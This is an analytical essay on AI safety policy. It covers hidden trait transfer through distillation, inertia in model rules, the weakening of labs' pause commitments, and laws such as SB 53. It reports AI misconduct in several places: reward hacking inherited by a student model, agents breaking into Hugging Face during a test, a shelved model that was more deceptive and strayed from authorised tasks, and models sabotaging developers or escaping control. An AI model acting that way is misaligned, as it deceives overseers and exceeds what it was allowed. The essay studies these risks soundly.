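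### Why the starting point matters

A short calculation suggests why the student should be a copy of the teacher's original model. A model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about JΔ. A training step that pulls the student's outputs towards the teacher's changes the student's weights by

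η·JᵀJΔ

where η is the size of the step and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between this change and Δ is η·|JΔ|², which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject, even lists of numbers, therefore tends to move the student towards the teacher in general.

The calculation holds only for small changes. It also fails if the student starts from different weights, because the gap between the two models' outputs then reflects all their differences, of which Δ is a tiny part.

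In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that telling a teacher model it loves cats shifts its internal activity in a certain direction, and that a student model trained on the teacher's numbers learns nearly the same shift. When they removed the shift from the teacher before it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed on. But different models represent the same idea with different directions. Pushing the model OLMo along its own direction for a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that another model, Qwen, wrote while it had the same trait.

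Both accounts imply that hidden traits shouldn't pass between rival companies' models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that they can, though usually only weakly. They trained thousands of students on teachers' number lists and compared them with controls, students that had learned from a model with no special preference. Most of the models were versions of Pythia, a small language model with 160 million weights:

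| What teacher and student had in common | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

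The effect therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, but having one makes it much larger. Weak averages can also hide strong cases, such as one student in the fourth row that gained 61.1 points. Tang and colleagues also saw the effect after retraining a whole model, contrary to what Nief and colleagues had found. All these results concern harmless preferences in fairly small models. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the student's general language ability suffered.

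A student model can pick up much more from its teacher if it learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next word or word fragment, rather than from the teacher's text alone. Tang and colleagues had students write ordinary text and then learn from the probabilities the teacher would have given at each point. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and students that shared a starting point with their teacher had no consistent advantage. A rival that buys a model's answers normally gets only the text, but a company can see its own models' probabilities, and anyone can compute those of an open-weight model.

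The choice of training examples can transmit a trait too. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used an existing set of questions, each with a better and a worse answer. For each question, the researchers measured how much more strongly a teacher model favoured the better answer when instructed to have a trait. They then trained student models only on the questions where the instruction made a large difference. The trait passed to students built on the teacher's own model and to students built on four unrelated models. Each example can look harmless on its own, so a company that inspected a rival's data line by line might miss the pattern.

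Filtering the text also does little to stop a preference from passing from teacher to student when both are the same model. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students learned from a teacher's faithful paraphrases of other people's writing. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference.

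These experiments suggest that a rival that distils Claude will mostly get the traits that Claude's answers show, and only traces of any hidden ones. Anthropic can't rely on distillation to spread its safety training, and its rivals have limited reason to fear inheriting faults they can't see. Companies that build on the same downloadable model are more exposed to hidden faults because their models share a starting point. One company's data could pass a fault to another's model even after a filter removed every visible trace of it.

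The starting point also matters within a company. A new model shares its predecessor's starting point if its training continues from the predecessor's weights, but not if it is trained from scratch. Developers seldom reveal which method they used, so outsiders can't tell how much hidden inheritance of traits to expect. Training on an older model's probabilities, which Tang and colleagues say is becoming more common, could pass on traits in either case.

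### Why new models resemble old ones

Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that rules written for today's models could govern much more powerful ones. OpenAI intends its specification to apply only up to three months ahead, and Anthropic expects its constitution to change in important ways. But Forethought identifies four kinds of inertia that could carry the behaviour these documents describe into later models.

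**Direct inertia** occurs when behaviour passes from one model to the next without a deliberate human choice. Companies set a model problems with checkable answers, keep the reasoning that succeeded and train the next model on it. The old model's values can carry over in this process, even though the companies select the reasoning for its success. In one experiment, researchers told a model to be a "reward hacker", meaning that it should look for tricks that pass a test without solving the problem. They trained a new model only on reasoning from attempts in which the first model hadn't cheated, and the new model still inherited the tendency to cheat. In this case the tendency may have been visible in the training data, because the reasoning could mention cheating even where the model didn't go through with it.

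Forethought thinks developers can probably overcome direct inertia for specific, noticeable behaviour by training against that behaviour. Broad attitudes and goals could be much harder to change quickly. A company can test whether its models have stopped using a certain phrase, but it has no equally simple test for whether they care about being honest.

**Institutional inertia** comes from the effort a company has already put into its rules. Lawyers, engineers and executives agreed on the current text and would have to agree again on any change. The company may have built its training methods around rules, as OpenAI has, or around character, as Anthropic has. It has also seen the current rules used in billions of conversations, so it knows most of their faults, while new rules would have unknown ones. The people who wrote the text are also proud of it. Forethought therefore expects small,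 gradual revisions.

Forethought worries most about a period in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems, perhaps doubling in intelligence every week for two or three months. Under that pressure, supervisors might pass the old rules on to each new model without really deciding to. Forethought acknowledges that people dispute whether this will happen, and that AI could help rewrite the rules in time. It doubts that this help would be enough, because success is harder to define in writing rules than in research, and a model with bad goals could use the rewriting to sabotage its developers.

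**User-and-developer inertia** may help preserve alignment practices, much as it did Amazon's S3 commands. Businesses build software on the assumption that an AI model will refuse plainly harmful requests. If its successor didn't, they would have to add their own filters. The comparison between alignment practices and lamp tests is therefore imperfect, because customers' software can depend on a model's refusals but not on a test carried out before release. The need for compatibility could protect a model's visible behavior while leaving the company free to cut safety work that customers don't see.

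Users also get attached to a model's manner. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many people complained that it restored the model for paying users within days. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so their attachment delayed the change by about six months. Forethought adds that this kind of inertia affects only existing uses of AI, and the most important uses may not have begun.

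**Norm-setting inertia** arises when the public knows how models behave and would notice a change. If everyone expected chatbots to be impartial about politicians and their own makers, a government that demanded a loyal one would attract protests, and a company that supplied it might lose customers. Forethought thinks this would protect good standards more than bad ones, but is unsure how strong the effect is. It suggests that such norms could become stronger if fewer companies were able to train leading models, and weaker if more were.

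Having fewer companies could easily make safety norms less stable rather than more. After a shakeout, a change is easier to notice but harder to punish, because dissatisfied customers have fewer places to go. Meta's revenue kept growing after it dropped its American fact-checkers.

### Obedient or ethical AI

Public expectations are also central to MacAskill and Davidson's argument in *The importance of AI character* (2026). They contrast an "obedient" AI, which follows instructions except in rare cases, with an "ethical" one, which acts on a richer moral understanding and steers towards the long-term interests of its user or society. Suppose an AI that manages deliveries for a large company notices that a member of a doomsday cult is ordering DNA samples and laboratory equipment. An AI trained only to do its job would do nothing, while one trained to be a good citizen would alert the authorities.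 MacAskill and Davidson argue that the choice between the two matters a great deal, though they don't claim that the ethical AI is always better.

They think either type could become the stable outcome. The public has no firm expectations yet, so the first widely used AIs will help form them, and companies will then build what people expect. People used to AIs with ethical commitments will be horrified by an AI that helps with something cruel, while people used to AIs as instruments will find it natural for an AI to assist with anything legal. Regulation, training data, the habits of a company's staff, and the use of one generation of AI to help build the next could further entrench either outcome.

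This resembles Arthur's island of drivers, but the pull towards uniformity is weaker, because one person's obedient chatbot hardly affects a neighbour who prefers an ethical one. Both kinds could last, as newspapers with different politics do. Uniformity would probably have to come from law or from a few companies controlling the market. MacAskill and Davidson expect that only a handful of companies will lead, and that they may copy whatever seems to work for the others. They also take seriously the objection that competition will override such choices.

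They cite large changes in attitudes to nuclear power, the pesticide DDT and facial recognition as evidence that opinion is malleable. These changes support the claim that the public could come to accept either kind of AI, but also suggest that people could change their minds after settling on one.

The industry has not settled on either kind so far. MacAskill and Davidson note meaningful differences between Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, and the two largest specialist developers still take different approaches in their specifications.

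### OpenAI's rewrite

OpenAI's rewrite of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 gives some evidence of how firmly a company holds to its own rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI organised the new version around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed most of its style rules and began to call the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

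OpenAI and Anthropic both now want models to use judgement and understand the reasons for their rules. But Mowshowitz (2026), who compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the contrast with Claude's constitution has widened, if anything. OpenAI still relies on principles and rules of action, and it dropped passages that told the model to love humanity and to be curious. OpenAI counted these among its rules on style, while Mowshowitz regards them as part of a model's character.

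The most important rules hardly changed. The red lines, which no user or developer may override, are the same, and the chain of command is essentially the same. One safety rule did change, and users can now waive the requirement that the model control the side effects of its actions. Mowshowitz regretted this change, though he reports that an AI model he consulted thought it made no practical difference because of what users could already do.

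Both sides of the argument therefore have some support. OpenAI could reorganise the whole document and discard much of it when it chose, so the text as a whole is not locked in. But it made a new case for the same core, as Forethought's account of institutional inertia would predict. This is weak evidence of inertia, since OpenAI may have kept the core because it still agreed with it. Stronger evidence would come from a company that wanted to abandon its central approach but found that its staff, customers or training methods made this too difficult, and no AI company has yet provided such a case.

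## Whether AI safety commitments survive rising costs

OpenAI gave up little by keeping the core of its Model Spec. A promise to stop training a model until its safeguards are ready is a harder test of lock-in, because keeping that promise could cost a developer billions of dollars and make it fall behind the leading developers.

MacAskill and Davidson think early choices about AI character could last, but they also set out the main argument against their view, which is that competition and customers' wishes will undo whatever companies choose now. The pursuit of profit, popularity and military power could push every developer towards AIs that are as helpful as possible, flatter their users and, in some settings such as military work, refuse nothing. Or customers might choose their own AI's character, so the developer's choice would hardly matter. Users can also get round a character they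 dislike, for example by splitting a forbidden task into parts that look harmless.

They offer four replies. First, companies with very different cultures succeed, so competition leaves some room for choice, and it would leave more if one developer were far ahead. Second, some valuable behaviour would hardly affect sales, such as how an AI acts in a constitutional crisis, which could matter enormously. Third, what customers and regulators demand depends partly on the AIs they have already encountered. Fourth, governments will predictably insist on certain limits, which companies could agree with them in advance.

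These replies work best for behaviour that costs companies little. If the objection and the replies are both broadly right, we would expect companies to keep their inexpensive safety commitments and drop the expensive ones unless they have a comfortable lead. We can check this against the history of frontier safety frameworks.

### How the promise to pause became conditional

In the first framework, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with stricter safeguards than the one below. It committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the safeguards, and to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. It also said that a model posing a catastrophic risk would not become acceptable just because rivals' models posed one too. It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such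 as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments.

Other companies made similar promises. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, as limiting a model's release or further development based on its risk level. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

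In October 2024, Anthropic added an exception for rivals' behaviour to the second version of its policy, thirteen months after ruling out such behaviour as an excuse. The exception, in a footnote, covered a rival that passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards. In that case, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in May 2025, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

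OpenAI followed in April 2025 with *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which states that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company also stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk.

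Anthropic then rewrote its policy. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide measures Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The main changes were:

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
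|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause or delay if safeguards aren't ready, with an exception for careless rivals | A commitment to delay only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required whatever rivals do |
| Protecting models from theft by hostile states | Required for the most capable models | Recommended to the whole industry |
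| Public reporting | Summaries when a new model came out | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic commits to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and it is clear that no rival is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every rival at that level has strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are as good. Anthropic also commits to match a rival's better safeguard when the cost is similar, but it does not promise to delay in that case. It clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which does not oblige it to do so.

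According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research institute GovAI, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals didn't match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards that it will raise if rivals raise theirs.

### A threshold that moved as models approached it

Another revision shows how a company can change a limit just before it would constrain it. From March 2025 Anthropic had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but that this was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0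 of its policy.

The next threshold is much higher. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), it is reached if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace for reasons that probably include automation. Doubling means two normal years of progress in one. For example, if AI developers' effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more chips, normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

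Anthropic had been working on the rewrite for much longer than two weeks, although the timing looks bad. It had also already decided to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, whether or not they crossed the old threshold, and its new risk reports cover some of the same material. The company therefore continued to report on risk but removed a threshold that it might soon have had to admit crossing.

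Anthropic published nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months. Some revisions tightened it. In April 2026, for example, the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board gained the power to request outside review of the risk reports. Other revisions narrowed the policy at a convenient time for the company. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated its third-level safeguards, it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats its security had to withstand.

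### Did Anthropic break its word?

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to provide, since the RAND research institute judged that nobody could yet protect a model against the most capable states. Firstpost, citing a statement to Business Insider, listed "heightened competition" as the first reason.

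All three relied on Anthropic's argument that if a careful developer paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument is plausible, but it is convenient for any company that wants to continue, and it depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals did not follow. But he accepted that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic's employees had never described the promise as conditional on other companies, and that the original text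 read as unconditional. The 2023 text supports the commenter's reading, because its only exception was for an extreme emergency. Karnofsky's account fits the text better from October 2024, though the exception concerning rivals was in a footnote.

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy at first but came to think it was better than the alternatives. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they argue that leaving the promise in place and then using the exception would have encouraged Anthropic to play down how much risk its models added. They still worry that other companies will cite the change as a reason to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that outsiders are asking why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

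### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison of company practice comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, from public documents and a survey, and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, choosing for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. The Future of Life Institute gave these results:

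| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

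"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping control of very powerful AI. The most relevant finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The reviewers thought these changes had undermined safety frameworks in general.

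The four companies retreated at different times. Anthropic's exception for rivals dates from October 2024 and OpenAI's from April 2025, so the exception may have spread from one framework to another, much as the frameworks themselves had. Shared pressure would explain the pattern equally well.

The same four companies once banned military uses of their AI but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic, however, kept the two limits that caused its dispute with the Pentagon. Competition for defence contracts is one of the pressures MacAskill and Davidson had in mind.

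The index has several weaknesses as evidence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, that several reviewers share its concerns, and that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies whose customers add their own safety controls to downloadable models. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers agreed. These weaknesses cast little doubt on the finding about pauses, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose own documents confirm it.

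One of the reviewers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, went further and said that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. Anthropic's policy allows it to proceed when overall risk is high, but requires it to publish its reasons. If those reasons rely heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, its board and its trust must both approve.

### Models that companies held back

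Companies have also held back models at some cost to themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability. Those organisations used it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. In June Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

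No written threshold seems to have forced this decision. Anthropic had removed its policy's references to cyber operations in February, after earlier listing them as a capability to watch. The restriction is therefore evidence that a company can hold back without a binding rule. But Anthropic also had relatively little to lose by waiting, since Epoch AI estimated that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. A developer that far ahead can wait two months without losing its customers to a rival with an equal model, and the publicity may even have helped. This fits MacAskill and Davidson's reply that a leading company has more room for choice.

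A written rule influenced a development decision at OpenAI. The company's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards during development, not just before release, for any model that reaches the "Critical" level. For hacking, Critical means that a model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. In August 2026 OpenAI found that it could not rule out this level for a forthcoming model called Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

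Less than two weeks later, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. It also began monitoring its models' reasoning and actions more closely. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20 per cent to the computing power the monitored work needs, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). If staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, the process stops. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first Critical model.

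OpenAI's leaders could have avoided much of this, because the framework lets them reject the advice of the company's safety group. Their restraint is therefore better evidence than the text of the framework. But OpenAI also had a recent reason to be careful, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. Astra was not involved, but another incident would have looked far worse. California later sued the company over the break-in.

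Later in September OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, reported that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble sticking to authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November instead, so it had no new flagship for some weeks while Google was releasing one model after another. The gap may have contributed to OpenAI's flat revenue that autumn, though nobody has separated its effect from that of GPT-6.2's weak reception.

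Customers would have noticed the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, so there were also commercial reasons for the same decision. The slowdown of the first Astra is a clearer test of safety commitments, because a model's hacking ability mostly endangers people other than the developer's customers.

### What lasted and what gave way

Companies have kept their safety frameworks much more consistently than the binding commitments in them. As far as the index shows, every developer that had published a framework still had one in 2026, and several had made theirs longer. OpenAI and Anthropic each added a separate document to meet new legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) said its new document explains how its practices align with California and EU laws, while its original framework remains the basis of its own approach.

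| Part of the framework | Cost of keeping it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | Staff time | It lasted |
| Filters and access controls against weapons misuse | Reasonable, by Anthropic's account | Anthropic now promises them whatever rivals do |
| Full testing for dangerous abilities | Time from specialist teams | Anthropic extended the interval from three months to six in 2024 |
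| Protection against theft by states | Very high, and perhaps unachievable alone | Anthropic turned it into advice to the industry |
| Pausing | Sales and possibly the company's position | It became conditional |

The condition for keeping a costly rule, c < g × m + p, explains this order quite well. Publishing a framework costs so little that even a small penalty for stopping is enough to keep companies doing it. Filters against weapons misuse cost more, but a company that dropped them would risk being blamed for an attack.

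A pause differs from the other items because its cost depends heavily on rivals. Suppose that a six-month delay would lose a developer $8 billion if its four rivals carried on, but that it would save $6 billion of this if all four delayed as well. Suppose also that breaking its promise would cost it $3 billion in lost trust, departing staff and lawsuits. These figures are invented, but they show the problem:

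- If all four rivals delay, keeping the promise is worth 6 + 3 = 9, more than its cost of 8, so the developer waits.
- If three delay, it is worth 4.5 + 3 = 7.5, so the developer carries on. One careless rival is enough.
- If the developer has no close rival, customers have nowhere better to go. The delay might cost only $2 billion, and the $3 billion penalty alone is enough to make it wait.

Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, when it has a clear lead and when its rivals are careful, and the promise holds in the same two situations in this example. Its revised policy can therefore be read as an honest description of when a company will bear the cost of pausing. On that reading, the 2023 promise was probably never locked in, because it held only as long as nobody tested it.

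On these assumptions, a shakeout would make pauses easier to sustain because fewer rivals could undermine them. It would help less if the survivors included developers without a full framework, such as Mistral and the Chinese companies in the index.

The record also includes moves towards stricter rules. After the summer's incidents OpenAI began to rewrite its framework, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, the detailed arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal to work towards. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that OpenAI said its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. On 30 November its leaders,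 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on common limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. That would deal with the weakness in the example, provided that every serious rival signed up and could see that the others were complying.

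## How law and audits could fix company practices

OpenAI's leaders want developers to agree on common limits, but one serious rival could undo the agreement by refusing. A law can bind that rival. Legislators seldom invent safety rules from scratch, though, and usually codify existing industry practice, which means writing it into law, contracts or audit criteria.

### From company practice to legal duty

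Frontier safety frameworks have already gone through the whole process:

1. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023.
2. In May 2024, 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit to write their own.
3. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), describes frameworks as an existing "industry best practice" but finds that some developers report too little.
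4. Since January 2026, any developer that grows past the law's thresholds has had to do the same, whether or not it ever made a promise.

This took little more than two years. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Legislation could cover model specifications next. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that Congress require companies to be open about them.

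AI hasn't yet had a shakeout, so the leading companies whose practices legislators are codifying may not be the ones that survive. The laws could outlast those companies, as the SSL protocol outlasted Netscape, which developed it.

### What the laws and pledges require

| Instrument | Who it covers | Main deadlines and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
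| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models with yearly revenue above $500 million | Report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
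| White House accord, signed in September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. No penalty |

The New York figures come from the trade publication The Paypers. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's audit rule as the first in any state.

California took the outline of its law, SB 53, from the companies and let them decide most of the content. A framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, the security of model weights and updates to the framework. These four also appear in at least nine of the 12 frameworks that METR compared. The law lets developers choose their own thresholds and doesn't require them to say when they would halt a release or stop training. Like the EU's Digital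 Services Act, SB 53 mostly sets procedures.

It does define the catastrophes that a framework must address as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. To count, an incident must also involve a model that gave expert help with a weapon, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's control.

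California's SB 53 gets most of its force from requiring developers to comply with their own frameworks. The state's attorney general can sue a company for breaking a promise that it could once have dropped quietly. But the company can still rewrite the promise if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic made its promise to pause conditional less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and the law did not prevent this. The law may even encourage modest promises, since a company can be fined for breaking an ambitious framework but not for writing a weak one.

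The fine is small in any case, since a million dollars is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Bad publicity and lawsuits probably deter companies more. SB 53 makes both more likely, because it forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects safety staff who report a serious danger. That protection could matter more after a shakeout, when people with unwelcome ideas about safety have fewer other places to work.

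According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators weakened SB 53 to satisfy opponents. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

### Europe's code and Washington's pledges

The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign but must still obey the Act.

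The code also resembles the company frameworks in basing its risk tiers on what a model can do, but it leaves companies less choice. Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Three months before the code appeared, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk under its own framework. By signing the code, it accepted a duty to assess a similar risk, which restored part of the practice it had dropped.

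Signatories may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This is the closest any of the five instruments comes to codifying a pause. Signatories write their own criteria for "acceptable", but the EU's AI Office can demand information and run its own evaluations of models. It has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. If Anthropic's turnover continued at its third-quarter rate for a year, a fine of 3 per cent of that turnover would be about $2 billion, or 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation.

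The White House accord is modeled on a corporate audit. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord states that turning these measures into law may eventually make sense. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

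The companies set dates for these commitments in December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also write the minimum standards due by the end of January, so an auditor could confirm that a company meets a standard that requires very little. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the question is fair.

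Voluntary schemes can become effectively mandatory without a new statute. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 as voluntary in form, though it set up classified tests and a period for government review before a model's release. That same month, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public access. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the voluntary scheme has become a licensing system in practice. A developer that has seen a rival lose access to its market has good reason to take part in the scheme, so the penalty p can be high even when the written rule sets no penalty.

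### Industry custom in court

Negligence law can also turn a common practice into a duty. It makes people liable for harm they cause by taking less than reasonable care, and American courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of what is reasonable.

The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in 1928. Neither had a working radio receiver, so their masters missed the weather reports that would have sent them into harbour. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that the tugs were unseaworthy because adequate sets were cheap and "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

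Under this principle, if most AI developers test their models for help with biological weapons and one doesn't, a victim's lawyer can cite the others as evidence that it was careless. Each company that adopts the test therefore makes it riskier for the rest to go without. In the condition for keeping a costly rule, this makes g positive for practices like the lamp test, which customers never see. Even if all the developers dropped the test together, a court could still find them careless, so part of the penalty would remain.

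Negligence law works slowly because a victim must be able to prove what caused the harm. Large companies can also settle a claim before a judge decides what reasonable care requires. Published frameworks may help future plaintiffs compare what a company said it would do with what it did.

### What to leave to standards bodies

Legislators often refer to a published standard instead of writing technical detail into the law, and the standard then becomes binding in practice. The EU has asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for its AI Act. Companies that follow them will be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law.

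In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards about the strengths and limits of international standards, using bias in language models as a test case. The interviewees thought the established international bodies had good reputations and sound procedures, but said that few companies adopt international AI standards, partly because industry groups and government institutes publish competing guidance. In some industries a dominant customer can insist on certification, but AI has customers in every sector, so no single buyer has that influence.

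Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the traditional bodies should handle well-understood "trailing-edge" problems and leave "leading-edge" technical questions to newer, faster partners. This seems sensible for tests of dangerous abilities, which have changed a lot in three years. A formal standard written in 2024 might have required quick tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic's models soon passed those tests, but the results did not settle whether the models were dangerous. However, some of the faster institutions, such as the Frontier Model Forum, belong to the companies, so leaving the newest questions to them could let the leading developers draft the first rules on those questions.

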